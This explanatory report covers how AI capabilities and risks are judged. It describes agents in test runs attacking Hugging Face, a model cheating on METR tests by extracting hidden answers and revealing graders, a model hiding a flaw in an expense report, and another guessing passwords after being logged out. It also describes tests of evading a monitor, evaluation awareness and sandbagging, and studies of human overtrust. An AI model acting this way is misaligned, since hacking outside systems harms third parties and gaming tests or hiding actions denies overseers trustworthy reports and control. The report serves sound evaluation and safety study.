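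The agents' conduct was much harder to discover than their ability. OpenAI had the messages and the agents' written reasoning on its own computers but still took more than a week to connect them with the attack, and a chat user had no way to notice what the agents were doing.

### Why conduct in chat and in the tests differed so much

A conversation with Sol differs from the July test runs in its safeguards, the kind of work the model does, and what the model can access. Each difference explains a separate part of the contrast, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

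Chat users don't see this hacking ability because of safeguards. Sol ran in the tests without the public version's filters. OpenAI says those filters would have flagged the high-risk output, and METR thinks they would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, though it did not test this. Switching off a filter can allow a model to carry out an attack, but it doesn't explain why the agents chose a target that nobody had given them.

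The setting explains more of that choice. Agents in the tests worked for days, often on impossible tasks, and could read messages from hundreds of others. Chat users seldom give a model an impossible task and leave it running for days. OpenAI found that the agents were more likely to join the message board when it let them reason for longer. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

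After the incident, OpenAI also tested the effect of the setting directly by measuring how often a model tried to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym tasks, with and without the software and standing instructions used in ChatGPT. With them, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold. This is the most informative result on the contrast, because the tasks stayed the same while the model's surroundings changed. However, OpenAI calls the result preliminary in its technical report, and the company has an interest in showing that its products are safe. The test also can't fully separate the effect of the setting from that of safeguards, because some of the standing instructions are themselves safeguards, such as those in OpenAI's coding product that encourage the model to stay within bounds.

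If the hundredfold figure is roughly right, a model's politeness is weaker evidence of how it will behave as an agent. A model with a fixed character would behave much the same under different instructions and in different software.

Faults in the test environment explain how the agents reached real systems. OpenAI had given its agents a shared, internet-connected service that was not designed to keep users apart. It had also set impossible tasks by accident and left its monitoring off. AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose but did not tell them what was off limits. But OpenAI's case went beyond misconfiguration, because its agents found and exploited flaws that neither OpenAI nor the software's makers knew about. Faults in the test environment also don't explain why Astra sometimes ignored explicit limits in AISI's simulated tests.

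The research model's training is part of the explanation. Agents had received rewards in training for solutions they reached by cheating, and serious cases of unauthorised communication became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the model. The model may therefore have carried these habits into the July tests. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports the company's conclusion that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (the effort to make models pursue the goals their developers intend) as of security. That seems right, since stronger security would have kept the agents away from Hugging Face without changing what they were trying to do.

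### A critical rating and a public release

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, eight days after it published its report on the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra is the company's first model to reach the level of hacking ability that its safety framework calls Critical. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

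The public version refuses advanced offensive work, including writing code to prove that a flaw is exploitable, according to the blogger Alex Goryachev. It will still review code for security problems and help fix them. OpenAI added classifiers that can pause or stop unauthorised activity, and is gradually relaxing the limits for security professionals it has vetted.

There is good evidence that the safeguards worked for ordinary users of the public product in normal use, though much of it comes from OpenAI. The agents attacked other systems while their usual safeguards were off, no OpenAI customer's data was affected, and this conduct became far rarer with the ChatGPT software and instructions in place. Nothing in the incident reports suggests that somebody chatting with Sol was in danger from it.

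It is less reassuring about the risk to everyone else. The break-in at Hugging Face did not depend on whether its staff had ever used the model. A hundredfold reduction can still leave many attacks if there are many runs. If agents attacked outside systems in 10 per cent of runs like those in July, the reduction would leave one attack in every 1,000 runs, or 1,000 in a million. Everyday use would produce far fewer, because few people set agents impossible hacking tasks, but OpenAI alone launched tens of thousands of agents in its July tests.

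The safeguards also have to keep working as models change. OpenAI now relies heavily on monitoring what models write as they reason, but Futurum Group reports that Astra's reasoning is shorter than Sol's, which gives monitors less to examine. OpenAI also expects other companies' models, including open-source ones, to have comparable abilities soon, and its safeguards don't cover those models. One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident "a major warning shot" that might be the last.

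The opposing reading is that the public's experience of a model reveals very little about what it can do. The evidence for this is stronger, because it comes from AISI, METR and Hugging Face as well as OpenAI. This doesn't mean that every assistant is secretly dangerous, and a user may reasonably conclude from months of uneventful chat that the public version is unlikely to attack anyone during the next conversation. But the user would be wrong to infer from Astra's refusal to write attack code that it couldn't write any, as OpenAI's own rating shows.

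## What a test result can and cannot rule out: GPT-5.6 Sol and developers' risk ratings

Testers can switch off a model's safeguards and give it work that no chat user would, so their results are usually better evidence of its abilities than a conversation is. But even a careful test can leave those abilities uncertain. In June 2026, a few weeks before GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face, METR tried to measure how long a task the model could complete. It got three estimates, and the largest was more than twenty times the smallest. Developers have to make decisions based on evidence like this, and they often summarize it for the public in a phrase such as "very low" risk.

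### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR gives a model software tasks of different lengths, where a task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. It records which tasks the model completes, then fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the results, using the logarithm of task length. One way to write the curve is

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*),

where *P*(*t*) is the chance that the model completes a task of length *t*, *h* is its 50 per cent time horizon, and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. Because of the logarithm, going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten hours to twenty.

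Suppose *h* is 8 hours and *k* is 1. The model then completes half of all eight-hour tasks, 80 per cent of two-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 32-hour tasks. Its 80 per cent horizon is therefore two hours, the more useful figure for anyone who needs dependable work. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that a horizon does not measure how long a model can keep running. A model might finish an eight-hour task in minutes.

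The estimate is most reliable when the suite has many tasks both shorter and longer than the horizon. Beyond the longest tasks, METR has to extend the curve, and small differences in its slope can greatly change the estimated horizon. In a hypothetical case, a model completes 80 per cent of eight-hour tasks and the suite contains almost nothing longer. The model's horizon is 32 hours if *k* is 1, about 20 hours if *k* is 1.5, and about 80 hours if *k* is 0.6. METR would need results on longer tasks to tell which estimate is right.

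METR has few long tasks. When it introduced its current suite in January 2026, 31 of the 228 tasks were eight hours or longer, and in May it said that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

### Three estimates for one model

Sol's cheating made the measurement harder. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to mark its work. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

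| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It usually counts cheating as failure, but a model that takes a shortcut might have been able to do the task properly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do and puts the estimate far outside the range the suite can measure. Dropping the runs with cheating leaves no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and the interval then extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that shows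 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 for the same person in boots.

METR's method had worked better on earlier models. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, so the top of the range was less than five times the bottom. For Sol, the top is eight times the bottom if METR counts cheating as failure, and nearly 900 times the bottom if it drops the runs where the model cheated.

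The lowest estimate is probably the most useful for an employer, who gains nothing from a program that passes its tests by reading the answers. It is less useful for judging whether a model could escape a restricted environment, since finding hidden source code takes some of the same skills. According to METR, the cheating rate also depends on how testers word the task and set up the agent, so different instructions could change the estimate for the same model.

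METR still concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of other leading models. It did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research, or that it had reached the Critical level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR based these conclusions on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. This is a reasonable way to judge a model when the main test fails, but the trend would be least reliable if a model had made a sudden jump.

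METR also took some comfort from how openly Sol misbehaved. OpenAI had noticed the cheating and concealment and told METR about internal incidents, which suggested the company would notice worse tendencies too. METR added that it might become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

OpenAI was slow to trace the July attack to its own agents, which weakens that reassurance. METR had praised OpenAI's monitoring of models in use inside the company, but the attack came from test runs that lacked some of that monitoring. METR's observation may have been accurate, but good monitoring in one part of the company was weak evidence about monitoring elsewhere in it.

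### The arithmetic of a clean result

A clean result means that testers looked for a dangerous ability and did not find it. How much it should reassure people depends on how likely it seemed beforehand that the model had the ability, and how likely the test was to reveal the ability if it was there.

If 30 out of 100 models have the ability and a test reveals it 60 per cent of the time, the test catches 18 of the 30 and misses 12. Assuming the test never finds the ability in a model that lacks it, the other 70 models also get a clean result. That makes 82 clean results, 12 of them for models that have the ability. A clean result therefore lowers the probability that a model has the ability from 30 per cent to about 15.

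If *p* is the probability before the test and *d* is the detection rate, the probability after a clean result is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*).

With a detection rate of 95 per cent, the probability falls to about 2 per cent. Bringing it below 1 per cent would require a detection rate of almost 98 per cent. False alarms make little difference here. If the 60 per cent test wrongly flagged one in ten models without the ability, the probability after a clean result would be 16 per cent instead of 15.

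The starting probability matters more. As models improve, a new one is more likely to have a given ability, so the same clean result offers less reassurance. If the starting probability is 60 per cent, a clean result from the 60 per cent test still leaves a probability of about 38 per cent that the model has the ability.

Running more tests helps only if they fail for different reasons. A second test with the same detection rate and independent errors would lower the 15 per cent to about 6 per cent. If both tests miss the ability because the testers used the same poor instructions, the second adds no information.

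These numbers are illustrative, and for most real tests of dangerous abilities nobody knows the detection rate. One way to estimate it is to give testers models known to have the ability and count how many they catch. Without such a check, a developer who reports that a test found no dangerous ability is relying on an unstated guess about how good the test was.

### What lowers the chance of detection

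Weak elicitation is the most familiar problem. Two ordinary settings almost tripled Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, and refusals can lower a model's score on a biology test even if it can answer the questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, says that getting the most scientific help out of a model remains "challenging and error-prone", even for experienced researchers.

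The card also shows how hard it is to interpret a failure. On Anthropic's automated biology tests, Opus 5 did about as well as the company's Claude Mythos 5, and sometimes slightly better. Anthropic then had each model plan a 24-hour, $10,000 project to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical related protein. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one attempt and none in another, because it got stuck checking its own work.

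Anthropic used this result to support its judgement that Opus 5 is less capable than Mythos 5 and falls below the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. That threshold concerns what a well-resourced team could do with the model, but in the experiment the model worked alone. A scientist might have interrupted the pointless checks and got the designs. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not run such experiments at scale. It also ran no expert testing sessions or uplift trials for Opus 5, because it judged that the model did not exceed Mythos 5.

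Tests also detect less when their tasks are too short or too easy. Anthropic used to run a set of research tasks to rule out dangerous levels of ability in AI research. A model that failed them almost certainly could not speed up such research much, so failure was reassuring. Opus 5 beats the top human thresholds on all but two of them. These results don't show that it can do a researcher's job, but Anthropic accepts that the tasks no longer provide evidence that it can't.

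Anthropic now relies mainly on its experience of using the model. Its staff worked with Opus 5 extensively before release and judged it far from able to replace them. The company's internal measures also showed no sustained doubling in its pace of progress due to AI, though it publishes only some of them. Months of real research work can reveal weaknesses that a short test would miss, so thezvi's complaint in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic is now "going on vibes" understates the evidence. Still, outsiders can't repeat the staff's experience, and people who see a model's mistakes all day may underrate it.

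Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make a test of conduct miss bad behaviour that would appear elsewhere. In September 2025 Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2 to 20.6 per cent during one experimental training run. Suppose a test detects a dangerous tendency 95 per cent of the time when the model does not recognise the test. If the model recognises it 20.6 per cent of the time and always behaves well when it does, the detection rate drops to about 75 per cent. If the probability that the model has the tendency was 30 per cent before the test, a clean result lowers it only to about 10 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent if the model never recognised the test.

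Counting how often a model mentions being tested probably underestimates how often it suspects a test. In one set of AISI's tests of Opus 5, reproduced in Anthropic's card, the model brought up the possibility unprompted 9.8 per cent of the time. When AISI asked it to tell real usage data from imitations, it was right 95 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the older Opus 4.7. AISI concluded that it could not be confident the model would behave as well in real use.

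Anthropic also looked for awareness that the model did not put into words, using a tool that turns a model's internal activity into short descriptions. In an expense audit, Opus 5 noticed that it might count one receipt twice and wrote in its reasoning that it would mention this. At the same point, the tool produced phrases such as "the grader likely won't care", although nobody had told the model about a grader. The final report counted the receipt twice without mentioning the problem. The tool's descriptions may be inaccurate, but the model's written reasoning did not match what it did.

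A model that recognises a test could also underperform deliberately so that testers underestimate its ability, or behave worse than usual because it thinks nothing is real. The second possibility could explain the attacks by Anthropic's own models during hacking tests. But Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when Anthropic altered one transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation.

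### "Cannot rule out", "very low" and "low"

In August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level of hacking ability. This could mean that the model had come close to the threshold or that the tests were too weak to show whether it had reached it. Basing a decision on "cannot rule out" is still more cautious than basing it on a lack of evidence for the ability, because the developer has to prepare for the ability until somebody shows it is absent. OpenAI had given Astra the Critical rating by the time it released the model in September. OpenAI's own tests and outside tests by Irregular had both found a large improvement over earlier models.

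Anthropic's phrases describe a risk, which depends on conduct and precautions as well as ability. The "alignment risk" it called "very low" for Opus 5 is the risk that its models would act against the developer's intentions in ways that substantially enable a very harmful outcome. The rating did not cover people who misuse the model. The same card describes the remaining catastrophic risk from help with known chemical or biological weapons as "low but still not negligible".

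Anthropic based its risk rating for Opus 5 heavily on comparison with earlier models. It had already rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than" for earlier models, and the risk from Claude Fable 5 as "very low" too. It argued that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and no more worrying in its conduct. As new evidence, it ran about 3,200 sessions in which one AI model probed Opus 5's behaviour in a simulated situation and another scored the results. Opus 5 did better overall than any earlier Anthropic model. But the models that did the probing and scoring were all Anthropic models, so they could share a blind spot with Opus 5.

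Anthropic also monitored its internal use of Opus 5. Fewer than 0.01 per cent of the outputs it checked involved attempts to get around restrictions or gain improper access to a service, though a rate just under that could still mean almost 100 attempts in a million outputs. In one case, an earlier version was accidentally logged out and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic did not consider such behaviour a significant risk, because the model was trying to finish the user's task.

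Anthropic can trust this evidence only if Opus 5 cannot easily hide what it is doing, so the company tested that as well. It told the model to complete a harmful side task during its main job without making an AI monitor suspicious. Opus 5 succeeded about 4 to 5 per cent of the time in one set of tasks and less than 1 per cent in another. These low scores support the rating, provided the testers got the model's best performance.

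Three weeks after Opus 5's release, Anthropic raised its general rating to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosure of these incidents. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic thought its arguments "likely still support" the old rating but raised it because it was less sure of them.

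The new rating was therefore already in place when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and the model's *System Card* (2026) says the risk "remains" low. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model had the best scores so far on Anthropic's automated audit of behaviour. Anthropic had also added longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations based on real incidents. A reader who compared only the cards for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 might still think that the newer model behaved worse. Better test results and a worse risk rating are compatible if the incidents gave people reason to trust the tests less.

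The ratings "low" and "very low" are easy to mix up, even inside Anthropic. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had described the risk as "low" while the detailed section called it "very low". Anyone who read only the uncorrected summary would have seen the "low" rating two months before Anthropic adopted it.

### Who checked the ratings

Outsiders have usually checked only parts of the evidence for these ratings, but a developer can easily give the impression that they endorsed all of it. AISI tested whether Opus 5 would sabotage AI safety research, refuse to help with it, or recognise that it was being tested. The model did not sabotage research when left to act on its own. When AISI had it take over work that a model had already begun to sabotage, it actively continued the sabotage in only 2 of 1,482 cases. The rate for Mythos 5 was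 13.6 per cent. The Opus 5 results are good news about one route to harm, but AISI said it had not covered others and had tried a limited range of situations. It did not assess Anthropic's "very low" rating.

Anthropic names METR and a company called Frontier Design among the outside evaluators who tested Opus 5.5 before release. In its summary of the card, it cites external testing to support its conclusion that the model is still far from replacing Anthropic's scientists in AI research. For misalignment risk, the summary refers readers to Anthropic's own August report, so it gives no outside confirmation of the "low" rating.

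*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from the company's models of summer 2025 was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report with an internal review and an independent one by METR. METR's review of the whole argument is stronger outside scrutiny than a set of extra tests, because the reviewer can object to the argument's assumptions.

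METR's independence from OpenAI was limited. It evaluated Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal staff to approve its post. METR says the staff were checking for confidential information, and that it did not change its conclusions or tone for them. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

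### What a warranted statement of safety would specify

Engineers in other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, which demand more than a one-word rating. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The context is important for language models because the same model may be safe enough behind a filtered chat window but unsafe as an agent with its filters off and internet access.

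To make a defensible claim about risk, a developer would have to specify the model version, its safeguards and the tools it can use, as well as which harm it means, who might cause it and how much risk it considers acceptable. If the developer relies on a test that found no sign of an ability, readers need a reasoned estimate of how often the test would have revealed that ability if the model had it. For example, the developer might claim that a certain chatbot, with its filters on and no access to a command line, is unlikely to help a novice attack a company's network. It could support this claim with tests on an unfiltered version, a trial with novices and attempts by outsiders to get past the filters.

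If the argument relies on safeguards, the developer also has to show that they are switched on everywhere. The Next Web reports that Mythos Preview ran for roughly two weeks on an access path without the filters that block biological content. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took the model or reached customers' data. But any claim that depended on the filters did not apply to that path during those two weeks.

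Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is structured much like a safety case. It breaks the "low" rating into eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that known misalignment is unlikely to do much harm, and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. Some of the supporting claims are modest. For example, Anthropic says its experience with adversarially designed training makes severe hidden misalignment only "somewhat unlikely". The report also lists ways the argument could fail. One is that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

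This is much more useful than the word "low" alone, because a critic can say which claim is wrong, but it doesn't guarantee that the claims are right. One of the eight is that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways its models could cause harm. That is very hard to test, because a danger nobody has thought of won't be on the list. The report includes Claude's review of the assessment, but that can't replace a review by someone outside the company.

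A safety statement also needs expiry conditions, such as a new tool, further training or an incident that casts doubt on the tests. Anthropic's "very low" rating for Opus 5 was out of date after three weeks, although the company had reported no new dangerous ability in the model.

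## How users and the public judge what a model can do

Most people will never read a developer's risk report, so they judge a model by its answers and the way it writes. They may believe an answer too readily, as some participants in the medical trial did, or they may wrongly decide that the model is too weak or too kind to do any harm, which is misplaced reassurance. Researchers have studied the first mistake far more than the second.

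The same person can easily overestimate a model on one task and underestimate it on another. Someone may accept whatever a chatbot tells her about a film and still feel certain that it couldn't help anyone break into a company's network. In each case she is using what she has seen the model do to guess at what she hasn't seen it do.

### From one answer to the next task

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of people's guesses about which questions a language model can answer. Participants in an online survey estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks and covered subjects including law, arithmetic and moral philosophy.

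For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, it was more often because of a wrong answer than a right one.

Vafa and colleagues used these data to argue that a better model can do worse in practice. The share of questions a model *f* gets right in use is

Σₓ *h*(*x* | *f*) × *t*(*x*, *f*),

where *h*(*x* | *f*) is how often people give the model question *x*, and *t*(*x*, *f*) is 1 if it answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Improving the model raises *t* for some questions, but it may also change *h*, because people start giving it questions it can't answer.

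Their example involves two models that both do arithmetic perfectly. One can do nothing else, and its user knows this and gives it only arithmetic, so it is always right. The other can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. Its user assumes it can do all mathematics. If she gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it will be right only two-thirds of the time, although it can do more than the first model.

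Vafa and colleagues trained a program to predict how people's beliefs about a model would change, then compared the predicted beliefs with the actual results of eight models. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4's results matched people's expectations best. But GPT-4 scored worst of the eight for cautious users, who would use a model only if they were at least 99 per cent sure it would answer correctly.

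This second result is weaker than it sounds. The scores ranged from 0.379 at worst to 0.392 at best, on a scale from 0 to 1, and came from 500 sampled pairs of questions. At the 99 per cent setting, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt a model on the questions it gets wrong, so making fewer mistakes does not raise a model's score. Participants also did not choose what to use a model for. The data do support the narrower conclusion that people were no better at anticipating the failures of a leading model of 2023 than those of much weaker ones.

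Rambachan's explanation, quoted in MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people*, is that people generalise about a model as they would about another person, but models don't have "patterns of expertise like people would". Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested this idea with 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82 per cent of them, and people solved 67 per cent on average. How hard people found a problem had no bearing on whether ChatGPT solved it. But participants predicting ChatGPT's results expected it to struggle with the problems that people find hard. Human difficulty affected these predictions about half as strongly as it affected predictions of another person's results, so participants allowed for some of the difference between ChatGPT and people, but not enough.

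Showing people a model's weak points doesn't necessarily fix this. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), participants learned which kinds of questions a model tends to get right or wrong. Some of them seem to have applied the lessons to the wrong topics. They expected the model to fail on 16 questions about moral scenarios before the teaching but on only 3 afterwards, possibly because those questions resembled a type they had just learned it was good at. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

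The models in the experiments of 2023 and 2024 are long out of date, and their scores can't be used to judge current ones. People's habit of generalising has probably changed much less. Better models could even make this habit more harmful, since a user who rarely sees a failure has few chances to learn where the model fails.

### Wrong advice in place of "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied what people do when they cannot see a model's failures. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, so that a model trained mostly on text would be likely to make up an answer. The model, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost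 every time. Participants could always leave a question blank or say they didn't know.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6 per cent. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers ran the experiment again with stored wrong answers. In the second run, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent.

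The next three experiments also counted correct answers. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. Declining to answer had no effect on their earnings.

| Experiment | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
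| 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With no money at stake, accuracy averaged 27.5 per cent without AI and 9.2 per cent with it. Only participants in experiment 2 rated their confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. With no money at stake, their confidence averaged 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. When money was at stake, it averaged 37.7 without AI and 73.5 with it.

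Press reports can make results from different groups of people look as if they came from one. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* lists a fall from 44 to 3 per cent in the share of questions people declined alongside the figures for accuracy and confidence. But in the experiment that measured confidence, that share fell from 17 to 1 per cent. "Twice as confident" is about right for the people with money at stake, while confidence among the others was about two and a half times as high.

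The fall in accuracy is the most worrying result. Attempting more questions can't by itself reduce the number of right answers, so some participants must have given up correct answers that they knew or would have guessed. In experiment 3, with no money at stake, the average person without AI got 1.7 of the six questions right and 2.4 wrong, and declined the other 1.9. With AI, the average person got 0.7 right and 5.2 wrong, and declined hardly any.

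Financial incentives made people somewhat more careful in experiment 3. They consulted the AI on an average of 4.5 out of six questions instead of 5.3, declined more often and got more right. But under the payment rule, the average person with AI would still have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for the average person without it. In experiment 4, the advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in many search engines, and the results were similar.

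Marcoccia and colleagues argue that, because the advice was usually wrong, following it can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool. That seems too harsh on the participants, who didn't know the questions had been picked to make the AI fail. A person whose chatbot usually gets facts right has some reason to believe it. If the advice had been mostly correct, replacing "I don't know" with the AI's answer would often have been an improvement, though Marcoccia and colleagues accept that they haven't tested this case. Their experiments show that people can fail to notice when they have reached a subject on which AI is unreliable, but not that people are foolish to use it.

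More capable models fail on fewer subjects, but the remaining failures are no easier to notice. The researchers also tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three were often right on most of the questions, but all three failed the hardest one, which asked what vehicle a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. A user who had checked a few of the other answers would have had good reason to trust the wrong answer to that question.

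People may also credit themselves with work the AI did. HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes two experiments in which about 500 people, half of whom used AI, solved logic problems from the American law school admission test. Using AI led people to overestimate how well they had done. Teaching people more about AI may not fix this. Welsch, who comments on the results, warns that such knowledge can be very technical and doesn't really help people work with AI systems.

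### Confidence, speed and a human manner

People may be confident in AI advice partly because of how certain the machine seems. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, Colombatto and Fleming (2026) ran seven small experiments on this, each with 52 to 113 participants. In most of them, participants watched an agent labelled "another person" or "robot" make a series of choices, such as which of two noisy images contained a striped pattern, and rated how confident it seemed. Software generated the choices in the same way under both labels.

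In the first experiment, people rated the robot as more confident than the person, at 54 out of 100 on average compared with 46. The gap was similar when the researchers called the machine a "computer algorithm" and showed no picture of it. It shrank to 4 points when the choices were about which of two countries had more people, and disappeared when they were about which emotion a face showed. In another experiment, participants changed their minds more often when the advice contradicting their choice came from an algorithm.

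Colombatto and Fleming traced the effect partly to what people already believed about accuracy. They let participants watch one algorithm do well and another do badly, then made the two behave alike. Participants still judged the one that had done well earlier to be about 4 points more confident. The effect weakened as people watched the machine for longer.

None of the machines in these experiments wrote text, but the results may still help explain how people react to chatbots. Participants in the first experiment took quick responses as a sign of confidence, more so for the robot than for the person. A chatbot usually starts to reply at once, and its reply is fluent, whether it has the facts or is making them up. People tend to hesitate when they have to invent an answer, but a chatbot doesn't give users that warning.

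A humanlike manner can make people's judgments of an AI worse. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, participants repeatedly chose between a person and an AI to solve mathematics problems. People solved 78 per cent of the problems that people find easy and 23 per cent of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66 per cent of both. The best policy was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. With equal numbers of each, this would solve 72 per cent overall, compared with 66 per cent if the AI did everything and about 50 per cent if people did.

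Each participant made 60 choices and saw the result of each before settling on a policy. For half of them, the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, and the instructions described it as if it were taking actions. The other half were given a "black box" described in neutral terms. In the first group, 34 per cent chose to use the AI for everything and 55 per cent found the best policy, compared with 15 per cent and 73 per cent in the second. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the differences are large. Apparently, the more an AI resembles a person, the more people expect it to have a person's pattern of strengths.

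The experiment changed several human features at once and didn't test warmth by itself, so it can't show whether a friendly tone would be enough. The persuasion experiments didn't vary warmth separately either.

A disclaimer that a chatbot can make mistakes appears beside right and wrong answers alike, so it doesn't help users tell them apart. The study of labels by Gallegos and colleagues suggests that people don't discount a message much just because they know AI wrote it. In experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, reminding people before every question that a wrong answer would cost them money helped more, but most of the AI's effect remained. A warning would be much more useful if it appeared only when the model was likely to be wrong, but the model or its developer would have to identify those cases.

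### How well models predict their own success

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of completing each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most were somewhat better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would complete from those they wouldn't. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although Anthropic's Claude models were improving.

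The gap can be very large on longer jobs. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 tasks that involved fixing problems in real software. They then gave each solution to a second agent built on the same model and asked how likely the solution was to be correct.

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
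| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Besides being too high, the estimates were almost the same for good and bad solutions. When one successful and one failed solution were picked at random, the successful one had the higher estimate 58 per cent of the time for GPT-5.2-Codex and 51 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A user who knew about the overconfidence could correct for it and expect only a third of the solutions to work, but the estimates would be little help in telling which ones.

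Asking several models doesn't solve this either. When Kaddour and colleagues had the three models estimate their chances before starting, all three agreed in 87 per cent of cases on whether the task would succeed, but only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were right. Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs worked better. It then rated 45 per cent of failed solutions as at least 70 per cent likely to be correct, down from 72 per cent. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the instruction lowered all the estimates by about the same amount, so it didn't help separate good solutions from bad.

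The problem also appears outside programming. In *SciPredict* (2026), models predicted the results of scientific experiments, and their stated confidence had little relation to their accuracy, while human experts' confidence did track theirs. But Barkan and colleagues cite a study of trivia and hand-drawn pictures in which models predicted their own results about as well as people did, or better.

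A model's internal activity may predict its success better than what it says about its chances. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that a simple statistical tool could predict from this activity, before the model had written anything, whether it would solve a mathematics or programming problem. The problems that were hard for the model by this measure differed systematically from those that people find hard. A developer could perhaps use such a signal to warn users when the model is likely to fail, which users can't judge for themselves because their own sense of difficulty misleads them.

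### Whether a modest model misleads as much as a boastful one

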